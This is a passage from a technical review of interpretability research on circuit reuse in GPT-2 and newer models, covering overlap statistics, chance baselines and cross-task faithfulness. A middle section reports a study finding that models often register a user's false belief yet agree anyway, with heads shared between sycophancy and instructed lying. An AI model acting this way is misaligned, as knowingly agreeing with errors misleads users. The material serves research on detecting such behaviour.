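The mover heads' response is more informative. For a fair comparison, Merullo and colleagues measured it on the 496 prompts that the model had answered correctly before the intervention. The movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right one rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. Across all the heads that the intervention did not directly change, those with the largest direct effect on the answer beforehand also tended to gain the most from it (a rank correlation of 0.69).

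The inhibition heads must have caused most of this response, because several of the main mover heads are in layers 15 to 18, and a head in layer 19 cannot affect earlier layers.

This successful prediction is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap. If the movers were generic components that matter whenever the model outputs a word from the prompt, they would also appear in both circuits, but there would be no particular reason for their attention to shift away from the colours that three earlier heads attended to. Wang and colleagues' account explains this shift, and they published it before Merullo and colleagues tested it on colours. The experiment comes close to the ideal of fixing an explanation on one task and using it to predict the results on another. It is also evidence of functional reuse, while the overlap only establishes locational reuse.

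Merullo and colleagues used random heads as a control when they tested the content gatherers, but report no such control for the repair. Adding one would strengthen the evidence. Forcing other heads in layers 12 and 13 to attend to the wrong colours would show whether the movers respond specifically to the inhibition heads.

The experiment also leaves open how much the model reuses this part of the circuit on its own. Without intervention, GPT-2 Medium does not use its inhibition heads to choose between colours. The result shows that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads still works in an unfamiliar setting, but not how the model normally arrives at its answers.

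Interventions can produce effects through pathways that a network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example from the Mary task in GPT-2 small. Patching a single direction in the activations of one MLP block strongly affected the model's choice of name by activating a dormant pathway, although the block's output normally depends very little on the order of the names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching that direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole block slightly increased it. It also notes that other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

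The pathway in the repair experiment is dormant in the colour task but active in the Mary task, so the intervention did not create it. The result therefore supports the claim that GPT-2 Medium has a general mechanism for ruling out alternatives, but not that the model applies it wherever it would be useful.

Merullo and colleagues speculate that the inhibition heads come too early in the model. The content gatherers, which identify the object in question, are mostly in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. The information from the content gatherers may not be complete in time for the inhibition heads to use it. If so, a deeper model with similar heads in later layers might not have this problem.

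### Other tasks and larger models

Merullo and colleagues also examined two tasks that they expected to have less in common with the Mary task. The first, from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. That paper found that GPT-2 small also used its greater-than circuit on some prompts where the correct answer was a smaller number, and so got them wrong. In the second task, the model must name the capital of a country.

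| Task | Components in the circuit | Attention heads among them | Overlap with the Mary circuit | Overlap with the colour circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 18 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Capitals | 16 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Merullo and colleagues express these overlaps as percentages of the new task's circuit, which gives 17% and 22% for greater-than and 25% for capitals. These percentages are not comparable with the 78%, because the 78% is a share of the heads in either circuit and because about half the components in the new circuits are MLP blocks. Those blocks could not have matched anything, since the searches on the Mary and colour tasks covered only attention heads.

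If only attention heads are counted, the Mary circuit and each new circuit share about 9 to 13% of their combined heads, far below 78%. But the shared heads make up between a third and just over half of the heads in each new circuit. They are induction heads in the greater-than task and mover heads in the capitals task. Heads like these may be generic components.

The movers also function somewhat differently in the capitals task. When the prompt is "The capital of France is", they attend to "France" but raise the logit of "Paris", which is not in the prompt. This counts as copying only under a broader definition that includes copying information about a word as well as the word itself.

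Merullo and colleagues already knew the colour task from earlier work and had noticed that it seemed to need a similar strategy to the Mary task. The overlap is therefore a successful prediction, but the 78% figure does not estimate how much two arbitrary tasks share. They say that they could not establish how general the circuit is beyond the tasks they studied. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly concludes that their results establish that reuse can occur, but that researchers should not assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

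The overlap shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues repeated only the first stage of the analysis, which finds the heads that act directly on the logits, and compared the ten most important heads for the Mary task with the ten for the colour task. In GPT-2 Large, five heads were on both lists, and all five were mover heads. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the two lists shared no heads.

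They then looked at how the top ten heads for the Mary task in GPT-2 XL behaved in the colour task. Four were movers in both tasks and one was a negative mover in both, although none was among the most important for the colour task. These heads seem to keep their function while other heads contribute more to the answer. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more possible paths from input to output, which makes it less likely to rely on the same heads for two tasks.

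This suggests that the unification criterion can produce false negatives. A researcher who compared only lists of important heads in GPT-2 XL would conclude that the two tasks have nothing in common. The preliminary results give some reason to doubt that conclusion, but the similarity of the full circuits is unknown because Merullo and colleagues did not trace the earlier stages in the larger models.

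### The channel from inhibition heads to movers

The repair experiment relied on a connection between heads several layers apart. In a follow-up, *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) returned to GPT-2 small and studied how that connection works by looking for it in the model's weights.

Elhage and colleagues had earlier proposed a composition score, which measures how strongly one head's output can affect another head. If A and B are the relevant weight matrices of the two heads, the score is

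‖AB‖ / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

where ‖A‖ is the overall size of A, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is high if the later head reads from the directions that the earlier one writes to. For whole heads in GPT-2 small it turned out to be very noisy, and pairs of heads with a known connection did not reliably score above random pairs.

The signal became much clearer when Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each matrix into 64 parts. Each part reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to one direction. In every inhibition head, one or two parts scored far higher with name mover head 9.9 than the rest did. In head 8.6, for example, the top part scored five standard deviations above the average. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, so each head used a very narrow channel.

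They tested these parts by deleting them from the weights one at a time. This generally reduced the difference between the mover's attention to "Mary" and its attention to the first "John" by 7 to 14%, although deleting the top part of head 7.3 had little effect. When they instead deleted everything except the top-scoring part of each inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, so these few parts alone preserved nearly half of it.

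The channel carries information about position. When Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a positive or negative multiple of its main direction, the sign determined whether the mover avoided the first or the second name, regardless of which name was correct. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that position matters more than the name, and it helps explain how the same signal could work on colours.

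A dormant pathway could also respond to an artificial signal like this one. To address this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the signal between pairs of closely matched sentences. The swap removed 97.5% of the logit difference and changed the model's answer 35% of the time. A direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose removed 111.5% and changed the answer 45.1% of the time. A large effect does not rule out a dormant pathway. The deletion experiments are stronger evidence against one, because deleting these directions should not have weakened inhibition if the model did not normally use them.

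Merullo and colleagues then designed a new task, called Laundry List, to activate the inhibition heads. The prompt lists several objects to buy and then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. The inhibition heads were active without any intervention, and they attended to the objects that had already been repeated. Unlike the colour experiment, this result is evidence that the unaided model uses these heads outside the Mary task. But because the task was designed for this purpose, it provides little evidence about how often the heads matter elsewhere.

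A single direction could only steer the mover head towards the first or last object. Three directions, one from each of three inhibition heads, could steer it to any object in a short list. Each object had its own region in this three-dimensional space, but the regions became small and fragmented when the list grew to around nine or ten objects. With three objects, setting the signal to a value in the correct object's region raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four.

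Merullo and colleagues conclude that limited space in the channel contributes to the model's difficulty with long lists. As in the colour experiment, they used the correct answer to choose the intervention. The improvement shows that a better signal would help, but it doesn't show that limited space is the main reason the model fails without that signal.

In ordinary web text, the inhibition heads were active mainly in lists and other places where the model should avoid repeating itself. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, the heads attended to the items already mentioned. These examples were selected, so they don't measure how often the heads have this function.

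Merullo and colleagues also found some evidence in another model, Pythia-160m, where one inhibition head influenced a mover mainly through a single part of its weights. They have not shown that the heads in GPT-2 Medium's colour experiment communicate in the same way, so the account of the channel and the repair result still come from different models.

The weights of GPT-2 small also suggested a connection missing from the Mary circuit. Among the parts of all earlier heads, one in head 8.3 had the highest composition score with the name mover 9.9. In tests with simple sentences, head 8.3 gave about 35% of its attention to a noun that suited the verb, such as "book" after "reading", and about 5% to one that did not. This suggests that it helps the mover find relevant words, much as the content gatherers do in the colour task. The causal evidence is weak, because adding the head's signal raised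 the mover's attention to the relevant word only from 9% to 12% on average, and not consistently.

More recent studies of the weights support parts of the circuit without starting from a task. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measured how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those another reads from. In GPT-2 small, the links from inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and two backup name movers were among the strongest. But links from the duplicate-token and induction heads to the inhibition heads did not stand out, even though Wang and colleagues had found them by path patching.

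In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) grouped GPT-2 small's heads by how strongly their weights connect them. One group of 30 heads contained all five heads that Wang had identified as induction heads, and two of the three name movers. Ablating the whole group removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated sequences of random tokens, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size, matched by layer. This supports the view that the name movers belong to a larger system for copying, but the other heads in the group could account for the loss, so the name movers may not contribute to copying random tokens.

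## How much overlap to expect by chance

Two circuits in the same model can share components without sharing a mechanism. To know whether the 78% overlap between the Mary and colour circuits is surprising, a researcher has to compare it with the overlap expected under a null model, which assumes no shared mechanism. Several null models are reasonable, and the expected overlap for the same pair of circuits varies greatly between them.

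### Measures of overlap

The 78% is a Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is low when the circuits differ greatly in size. If a circuit of 10 heads lies entirely inside a circuit of 100, J is only 10%. The overlap coefficient divides by the size of the smaller circuit instead:

O = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

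This gives 100% for the same pair, but a very large circuit will contain much of any small one, whatever the tasks are.

Both measures rise with circuit size even for random circuits. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction p of the model's components will have an overlap coefficient of about p and a Jaccard index of about p / (2 − p).

| Share of the model in each circuit | Overlap coefficient by chance | Jaccard index by chance |
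|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 25% | 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |

Two circuits that each contain 25% of a model would have a Jaccard index of about 14% by chance. The same index would be far above chance if each circuit contained only 2% of the model.

When researchers rank components by importance, the overlap they find between tasks also depends on how many top components they compare. A longer list can raise the percentage of components shared while bringing the overlap closer to what chance would give. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared the most important features for two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, using a dictionary of 65,536 features. The two top-10 lists shared 2 features, which is 20% of each list and 1,311 times the number expected by chance. The two top-500 lists shared 229, which is 46% of each list and 60 times the number expected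 by chance.

Rank correlation doesn't require a threshold. The researcher ranks every component by its importance for each task and calculates how well the two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). But most components matter little for either task, and they count as much as the few that matter a lot. In one of Pandey's comparisons, the rank correlation was 0.91 for Qwen3-8B and 0.89 for Phi-4, but the overlap among the top heads was 74% for Qwen3-8B and 25% for Phi-4.

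Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found the same weakness when they compared two fast methods of estimating how much each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections matters. The first method's ranking of all the connections agreed better with direct measurements, but the second often produced more faithful circuits because it did better on the few connections at the top.

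### A chance calculation for the 78% figure

The Mary and colour circuits have 29 and 28 heads, of which they share 25. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads in total.

Suppose that the two circuits were random sets of a and b heads from a model with N. Each head in the first set would have a probability of b/N of also being in the second, so the expected number in common is

a × b / N = 29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1

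The observed 25 is about 12 times as many. The probability of exactly k heads in common follows the hypergeometric distribution,

P(k) = C(b, k) × C(N − b, a − k) / C(N, a)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. For 25 or more, this comes to less than 1 in 10³⁰.

A task is not equally likely to use each of the 384 heads. Both tasks require the model to copy a word from the prompt, so suppose that only 60 heads (16%) are useful for copying and that both circuits come from those 60. For comparison, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* linked a group of 30 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads (21%) to copying.

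| Heads that either task could use | Expected number in common | Observed 25 as a multiple of this |
|---|---|---|
| 384 (the whole model) | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| 60 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 25.4 | 1.0 |

With a pool of 60 heads, any two copying tasks would show more than half of the observed overlap. The probability of an overlap this large arising by chance is still only about one in a billion. Chance would account for all of it only if the pool had about 32 heads, the number of distinct heads in the two circuits.

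The first null model tests whether the two tasks overlap more than random sets of heads would. A researcher can use it to support the claim that GPT-2 Medium has general-purpose copying heads. To claim that the two tasks share a particular algorithm, a researcher needs the second null model, which tests whether they overlap more than two arbitrary copying tasks would.

If head i has probability pᵢ of entering the first circuit and qᵢ of entering the second, and the two choices are independent, the expected number of shared heads is the sum of pᵢ × qᵢ over all heads. This equals ab/N when all heads are equally likely to enter each circuit. Usually, though, the heads likely to enter one circuit are also likely to enter the other, and then ab/N underestimates chance overlap.

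Multiples of chance are also hard to compare between models. In GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads, Merullo and colleagues found five heads in common between the two top-ten lists. The overlap expected by chance is 0.14 heads, so the observed overlap is 36 times chance, three times the multiple in GPT-2 Medium. Yet the Jaccard index is lower in GPT-2 Large, at 33% compared with 78%. The multiple cannot exceed the number of heads divided by the size of the larger set, which is 13 in GPT-2 Medium and 72 in GPT-2 Large, so the overlap is close to its maximum in GPT-2 Medium and half its maximum in GPT-2 Large.

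### More demanding null models

Almost any two circuits overlap more than two random ones would. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits for tasks as different as making a verb agree with its subject and naming a country's capital. The median Jaccard index of the pairs was only 0.11, yet nearly all of them passed the hypergeometric test, so the test cannot distinguish a shared mechanism from ordinary overlap.

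Important heads tend to cluster in certain layers, and this alone produces overlap. In a model with 10 layers of 10 heads, two random circuits of 10 heads would share one head on average. If both were confined to the last two layers, they would share five on average. A permutation test can account for this clustering by keeping the number of important heads in each layer fixed, shuffling which heads they are, and counting the overlap after each shuffle. Pandey ran this test on eight models, with 10,000 shuffles each, and the overlap between the two tasks remained significant in all of them (p < 0.0001).

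Another improvement is to match heads on output size. Some heads write large vectors to the residual stream whatever the prompt, so they rank high on any importance measure that depends on size. In Gemma-3-27B, the heads in the first layer had outputs about 100 times larger than those in other layers. The top-15 lists for two tasks shared eight heads, 70 times the number expected by chance. But the top heads wrote in nearly unrelated directions in the two tasks. Pandey concluded that the first layer's large outputs had distorted the ranking, and excluded the model from that part of the analysis. A null model that drew random heads of similar output size would have given a much higher expected overlap.

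The most informative baseline may be the overlap with unrelated tasks, because it includes every reason for overlap that applies to tasks in general. Merullo and colleagues' two extra tasks can provide this baseline. The greater-than circuit shared three attention heads with the Mary circuit and four with the colour circuit, compared with about 0.7 expected by chance. The capitals circuit shared four with each, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. These overlaps are 4 to 8 times chance, while the overlap between the Mary and colour circuits is 12 times chance. Relative to chance, the Mary and colour circuits therefore overlap 1.5 to 3 times as much with each other as with the circuits for unrelated tasks. Two tasks and three or four shared heads are too few for a precise estimate.

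### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

Pandey's study applies several of these baselines to a claim about sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Pandey asked whether a sycophantic model fails to detect the error, or detects it and agrees anyway. If the heads that respond to a false statement also respond when a user holds a false belief, that would suggest the model detects the error.

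The study covered twelve open-weight models from five companies, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy prompts, the user proposes a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the "lying" prompts, the model has to say whether a statement is true or false. The name refers to a signal that separates false statements from true ones, and the model does not have to lie. The two sets used different trivia questions.

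Pandey measured a head's importance by how much its average output differed between the right and wrong answers, then compared the top K heads for each task. K was the square root of the number of heads, so chance would give about one head in common. The overlap coefficient ranged from 40% (16 of 40 heads in Phi-4) to 87% (13 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B), with a median of 67%. The corresponding Jaccard indices range from 25% to 76%, so only the highest is close to the 78% for the Mary and colour circuits.

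The controls on Gemma-2-2B, the model with the highest overlap, show how much of it depends on judging correctness.

| Task compared with sycophancy | Heads in common, out of 15 | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false statements | 13 | 12 |
| Factual questions that keep the correctness judgement | 13 | 12 |
| The same comparison without the correctness judgement | 5 | 4.6 |
| Instructed lying, where the prompt tells the model to assert a falsehood | 6 | 5.5 |

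Unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic had 4 to 7 times the overlap expected by chance, much like the unrelated tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The fall from 13 heads to 5 is good evidence that most of the overlap comes from the correctness judgement, but it also shows that about a third of the heads would recur without that judgement. In the odds calculation for real mechanisms and task-specific fits, each recurring head is about 2.6 times as likely with the shared judgement as without it, rather than 12 times, as uniform chance would imply. The heads are also unlikely to be independent, so a researcher cannot multiply together one such factor for each of the 13 heads.

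The result for instructed lying is weaker. In Gemma-2-2B, its overlap with sycophancy is within the range for unrelated tasks, and in Gemma-2-9B it is 7 times chance, at the top of that range. Other models had more overlap, up to 25 of 34 heads in Qwen3-8B. Pandey presents instructed lying as a third task that uses the same heads, but the head counts in the two Gemma models do not support this.

The overlap also depends on how importance is measured. In three of the smaller models, Pandey repeated the ranking with activation patching, which measures a head's effect on the answer and not just the size of its output. The top-15 lists had 10 heads in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. With the original measure, 21 of the top 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were shared. Three shared heads is still more than the 0.2 expected by chance, but it is much weaker evidence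 for a common circuit.

Pandey also used path patching to measure the effects of 275 individual connections in Gemma-2-2B. The effects in the sycophancy and true-or-false tasks had a correlation of 0.993. The correlations between those tasks and instructed lying were also above 0.97, and the values in Phi-4 were similar. This is stronger evidence than a list of heads, because the connections must have similar effects in each task. However, a few connections with very large effects can dominate a correlation, and Pandey does not report the correlation with an unrelated task.

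The same comparison for features used film-review sentiment as a baseline. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top-100 lists for sycophancy and true-or-false statements shared 41 features. Sycophancy and sentiment shared 24, and true-or-false statements and sentiment shared 32. All three overlaps are far above the 0.15 features expected by chance, but they are fairly similar to one another. Pandey accepts that the shared features respond to evaluation in general, with some emphasis on factual correctness.

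Pandey tested opinions with contested claims that have no correct answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", and found that some of the same heads were important for opinions, sycophancy and true-or-false statements. In five models, the overlap was 51 to 1,755 times chance. Such large multiples can come from only a few shared heads, because three random lists of K heads from a model with N heads have K³/N² heads in common on average. In Gemma-2-2B that average is 0.08, so the 51-fold overlap is four heads.

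The same heads recurred for opinions, but their outputs were different. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the opinion direction and the factual direction had an absolute value below 0.14. In comparison, the cosine between the top heads' outputs for sycophancy and for true-or-false statements averaged 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the model. Opinions are therefore a case of locational reuse, and counting the shared heads would not have revealed the difference in their outputs.

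When Pandey set the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, the rate of sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, but accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey takes this to mean that the heads control deference and not knowledge. It also means that the model did not need these heads to judge factual statements, even though they had been identified as important for both tasks. Other components may have compensated, or the heads may respond to false statements without contributing to the model's verdict.

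In the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the shared heads also failed the test of necessity for sycophancy.

| Model | Effect of restoring the shared heads | Same for random heads | Effect of removing the shared heads | Same for random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +19.4% | +1.0% | +12.9% | +0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +13.1% | +0.7% | −5.2% | +0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +13.2% | −3.4% | −20.1% | −3.4% |

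Positive values are effects in the predicted direction. "Restoring" means patching the heads' activations from right-answer prompts into wrong-answer ones, and "removing" is mean ablation. Pandey attributes the negative values to redundancy, with other heads taking over in large models. This is plausible, but the negative values should still count at least somewhat against the circuit, since positive values would have counted in its favour.

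Pandey relies on two other results at this scale. Deleting the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised sycophancy by 10.5 and 27 percentage points, but the deletion affects every component that writes in that direction, not only the shared heads. In Llama-3.3-70B, the shared heads' direct effects on the output were more than 1,000 times as large as other heads' for sycophancy and true-or-false statements, but only 6 times as large for instructed lying.

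Retraining Llama-3.1-70B to produce Llama-3.3-70B cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%, but the overlap fell only from 57 to 51 of the top 72 heads. The overlap is therefore a poor indicator of how sycophantic a model is, which fits Pandey's view that the retraining changed what happens after the model registers the error.

### Running one task on another task's circuit

Overlap treats all components as equally important. Cross-task faithfulness, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how well one task's circuit performs another task. To test the greater-than circuit on the Mary task, for example, a researcher runs the model on a Mary prompt and leaves the connections in the greater-than circuit alone. On every other connection, the researcher substitutes the activation from a corrupted Mary prompt. The score is

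F = (m − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

where m is the result of this run, m₁ is the whole model's result on the clean prompt and m₀ its result on the corrupted one. A score of 1 means that the borrowed circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it is no better than the corrupted run.

Across nine tasks in GPT-2 small, overlap and cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 when overlap was measured in components and 0.83 when it was measured in connections. Most of this correlation comes from nearly identical circuits, which work on each other's tasks, and nearly disjoint ones, which do not. For pairs with intermediate overlap, the amount of overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuit for naming the category of an object (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for naming the country of a capital had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task,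 but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. The Jaccard index cannot capture this difference, nor can any other symmetric measure of overlap. Hanna and colleagues also measured the share of one circuit that the other contains, which can differ by direction, but it overestimated the similarity of several unrelated pairs.

A circuit can overlap heavily with a known circuit and still fail because it lacks a single connection. In GPT-2 small, the link from the input to the first MLP block is crucial for many tasks, and a circuit without it may fail completely. Hanna and colleagues tested the smallest automatically found circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in Wang and colleagues' Mary circuit. Its faithfulness on the Mary task was zero.

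A large circuit can score well on this measure across many tasks simply because it contains more of the model, which may partly explain the category circuit's success. A circuit can also score well because it leaves out components that work against the right answer. A high score shows only that the circuit contains enough of what the second task needs, not that its components do the same work in both tasks. The reverse experiment, cross-ablation, removes one task's circuit and measures how much performance on another task drops.

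### Linguistic and arithmetic circuits

In the 2025 study, Hanna and colleagues used both measures to test whether language models separate formal from functional abilities, as the human brain seems to. Formal tasks concern the form of language, such as grammar and plurals, while functional tasks use language for something else, such as tracking objects or recalling facts. The researchers compared five tasks of each kind in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

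Overlap showed almost no division between formal and functional circuits. The median Jaccard index, measured over connections, was 0.15 between two formal circuits and 0.11 both between two functional circuits and for mixed pairs. The average circuit contained between 0.7% and 3% of the model's connections, depending on the task, so chance would give an index of 0.015 at most. The Mary, colour and object-tracking circuits overlapped more than most, with an average index of 0.27, which extends Merullo and colleagues' finding to newer models and a third task.

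Cross-task faithfulness separated formal from functional tasks more clearly. The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 in the two directions between formal and functional tasks. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a separate group. The division was clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons. But a typical circuit recovered little of another task's performance, so the formal tasks resemble each other but don't share a complete mechanism.

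Tasks can also share a circuit just because their prompts look alike. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) controlled for this in five models in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* To control for vocabulary, they posed the same kind of arithmetic problem in numerals ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three"). To control for the input, they had the models spell out an expression in words without calculating the answer. The table gives some of the scores for Qwen3-8B, based on the top 2.5% of connections for each task.

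| Circuit from | Sums in numerals | Sums in words | Spelling out | Subject–verb agreement | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

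In the vocabulary control, the circuit for sums written in words did as well on numerals as the numeral circuit did, so the choice of symbols does not explain which connections matter.

The input control gave a less clear result. The spelling circuit scored 0.48 on sums, 80% of the score of the sums' own circuit, although spelling out an expression requires no calculation. Kisako and colleagues suspected that a circuit fixed at 2.5% included connections that spelling doesn't need. When they used the smallest circuit that reached 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuits transferred less. They conclude that the required ability determines the circuit more than the input does, but how strongly the results support this depends on the size of the circuits.

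The separation between arithmetic and language is also uneven. The arithmetic circuits were almost useless for the linguistic tasks, but the two linguistic circuits in the table scored 0.23 to 0.29 on sums, or 40 to 48% of the scores of the circuits found for sums. In Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model by a different developer, the corresponding circuits scored below 0.1 on sums.

Kisako and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism using tasks that require the same operation in both domains. One task was to pick the part of an arithmetic expression to calculate first, and the other was to find the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. Both require the model to work out which parts belong together. In Qwen3-8B, the sentence circuit scored 0.18 on the arithmetic task, compared with 0.57 for the arithmetic circuit. The arithmetic circuit scored 0.14 on the sentence task, compared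 with 0.69 for the sentence circuit.

The sentence circuit scored 0.18 on the arithmetic task, lower than the circuits for subject–verb agreement, pronouns and categories. Those scored 0.31 to 0.35, although there is less obvious reason for them to group the task's terms. Their scores may be high partly because the researchers scored only the first token of the answer. When the researchers scored the whole answer, the three circuits did worse. Cross-task faithfulness therefore needs a baseline from unrelated tasks, just as overlap does, and by that standard the 0.18 is not evidence that the model has a general mechanism for parsing.

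## Components that turn up in nearly every circuit

Even circuits for unrelated tasks in GPT-2 Medium overlapped with the Mary and colour circuits more than chance would predict. One likely reason is that some components are generic, meaning they matter for almost any task.

### Why some components matter for every task

The first MLP block is a good example. The Mary circuit contains only attention heads, but Wang and colleagues also removed GPT-2 small's MLP blocks one at a time. Removing the first made the model prefer the wrong name, while removing any other made little difference. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found the same block highly important for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. The paper suggests that the block acts as a "further embedding". An embedding is the vector a model first assigns to a token. If the first MLP block completes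 that vector, later components depend on the block whatever the task.

Many attention heads also behave alike across tasks because they attend mostly to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so even a head with nothing relevant to copy has to attend to something. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that the last token of a 4,096-token text often gave more than half its attention to the first token, except in the two lowest layers, and that removing the first tokens made the model perform much worse. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they keep the model from mixing too much information between tokens.

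According to *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), first-token heads make up 43 to 78% of all attention heads in models with about a billion parameters. They were the top candidates when the study screened for heads that link variables to their values. Ablating heads individually distinguished them from the heads that mattered for the task.

Heads that track position are a third likely source of overlap, since many operations depend on word order. In the Mary circuit, for example, the induction heads rely on previous-token heads. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond Patching*, 2026) looked for general-purpose components in GPT-2 small across twelve tasks. They used gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in each parameter, and averaged them over five paraphrases of each prompt. They classed a component as universal if its gradients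 pointed in similar directions for most tasks and it was important in those tasks.

Nine attention heads qualified, all in the first three layers. Zhang and colleagues associate them with induction and tracking position. Restoring the directions associated with these heads raised the logit difference on all twelve tasks, by between 0.86 and 4.51.

The most extreme cases are individual parameters, which are much smaller than a head. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) set a few of these, called super weights, to zero in five models. In OLMo-7B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In OLMo-1B, accuracy on science questions fell to 27%, close to random guessing. These parameters are necessary for answering science questions, but also for nearly everything else the model does.

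### How a generic component passes the usual tests

On every task, removing a generic component does more damage than removing an average component, so the generic component passes both a necessity test and a comparison with randomly chosen components. Both tests use only one task, so they cannot distinguish a generic component from one specific to that task.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) gave GPT-2 small four words followed by the first three again, and the model predicted the fourth 99.5% of the time. Huang zeroed each attention head in turn, picked the five with the largest effects on half the prompts, and tested them on the other half. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers as the five. None of the 1,000 random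 draws of either kind had as large an effect as the five selected heads.

Huang then removed the same heads while GPT-2 small did simple sums, which it never got right. The log-probability of the correct sum fell by about 0.27, two-thirds of the effect on copying. The gap of 0.14 between the two effects was not clearly larger than the gap for random heads (p = 0.078), and it shrank to 0.06 in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the selected heads did pass this test of whether they matter specifically for copying.

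Four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, as are most of Zhang and colleagues' universal heads. Both studies used GPT-2 small, but no head is on both lists. Researchers may agree that early heads tend to be generic without agreeing on which ones are.

### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani studied the problem in five newer models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the Mary task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a passage, and the ARC Easy and ARC Challenge sets of science exam questions.

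They estimated each component's importance with two fast substitutes for activation patching. EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, multiplies the difference between a component's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts by the sensitivity of the answer's log-probability to that activation. It averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts. RelP (relevance patching) computes a similar product but calculates the sensitivity with modified rules for tracing the answer back through the layers.

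For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the example's circuit Cᵢ is the top K% of components. The task's circuit S_P is the set of components that appear in at least P% of the example circuits. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

Reuse@P = average over examples i of |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

To test whether the task circuit was necessary, Li and Subramani set its activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing any large set of components does some damage, so they compared the result with that of removing a random set from outside the circuit, matched in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks.

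necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

They measured specificity by cross-ablation. Let Δ(A, B) be the accuracy that the model loses on task A without task B's circuit. Then

specificity gap of A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks

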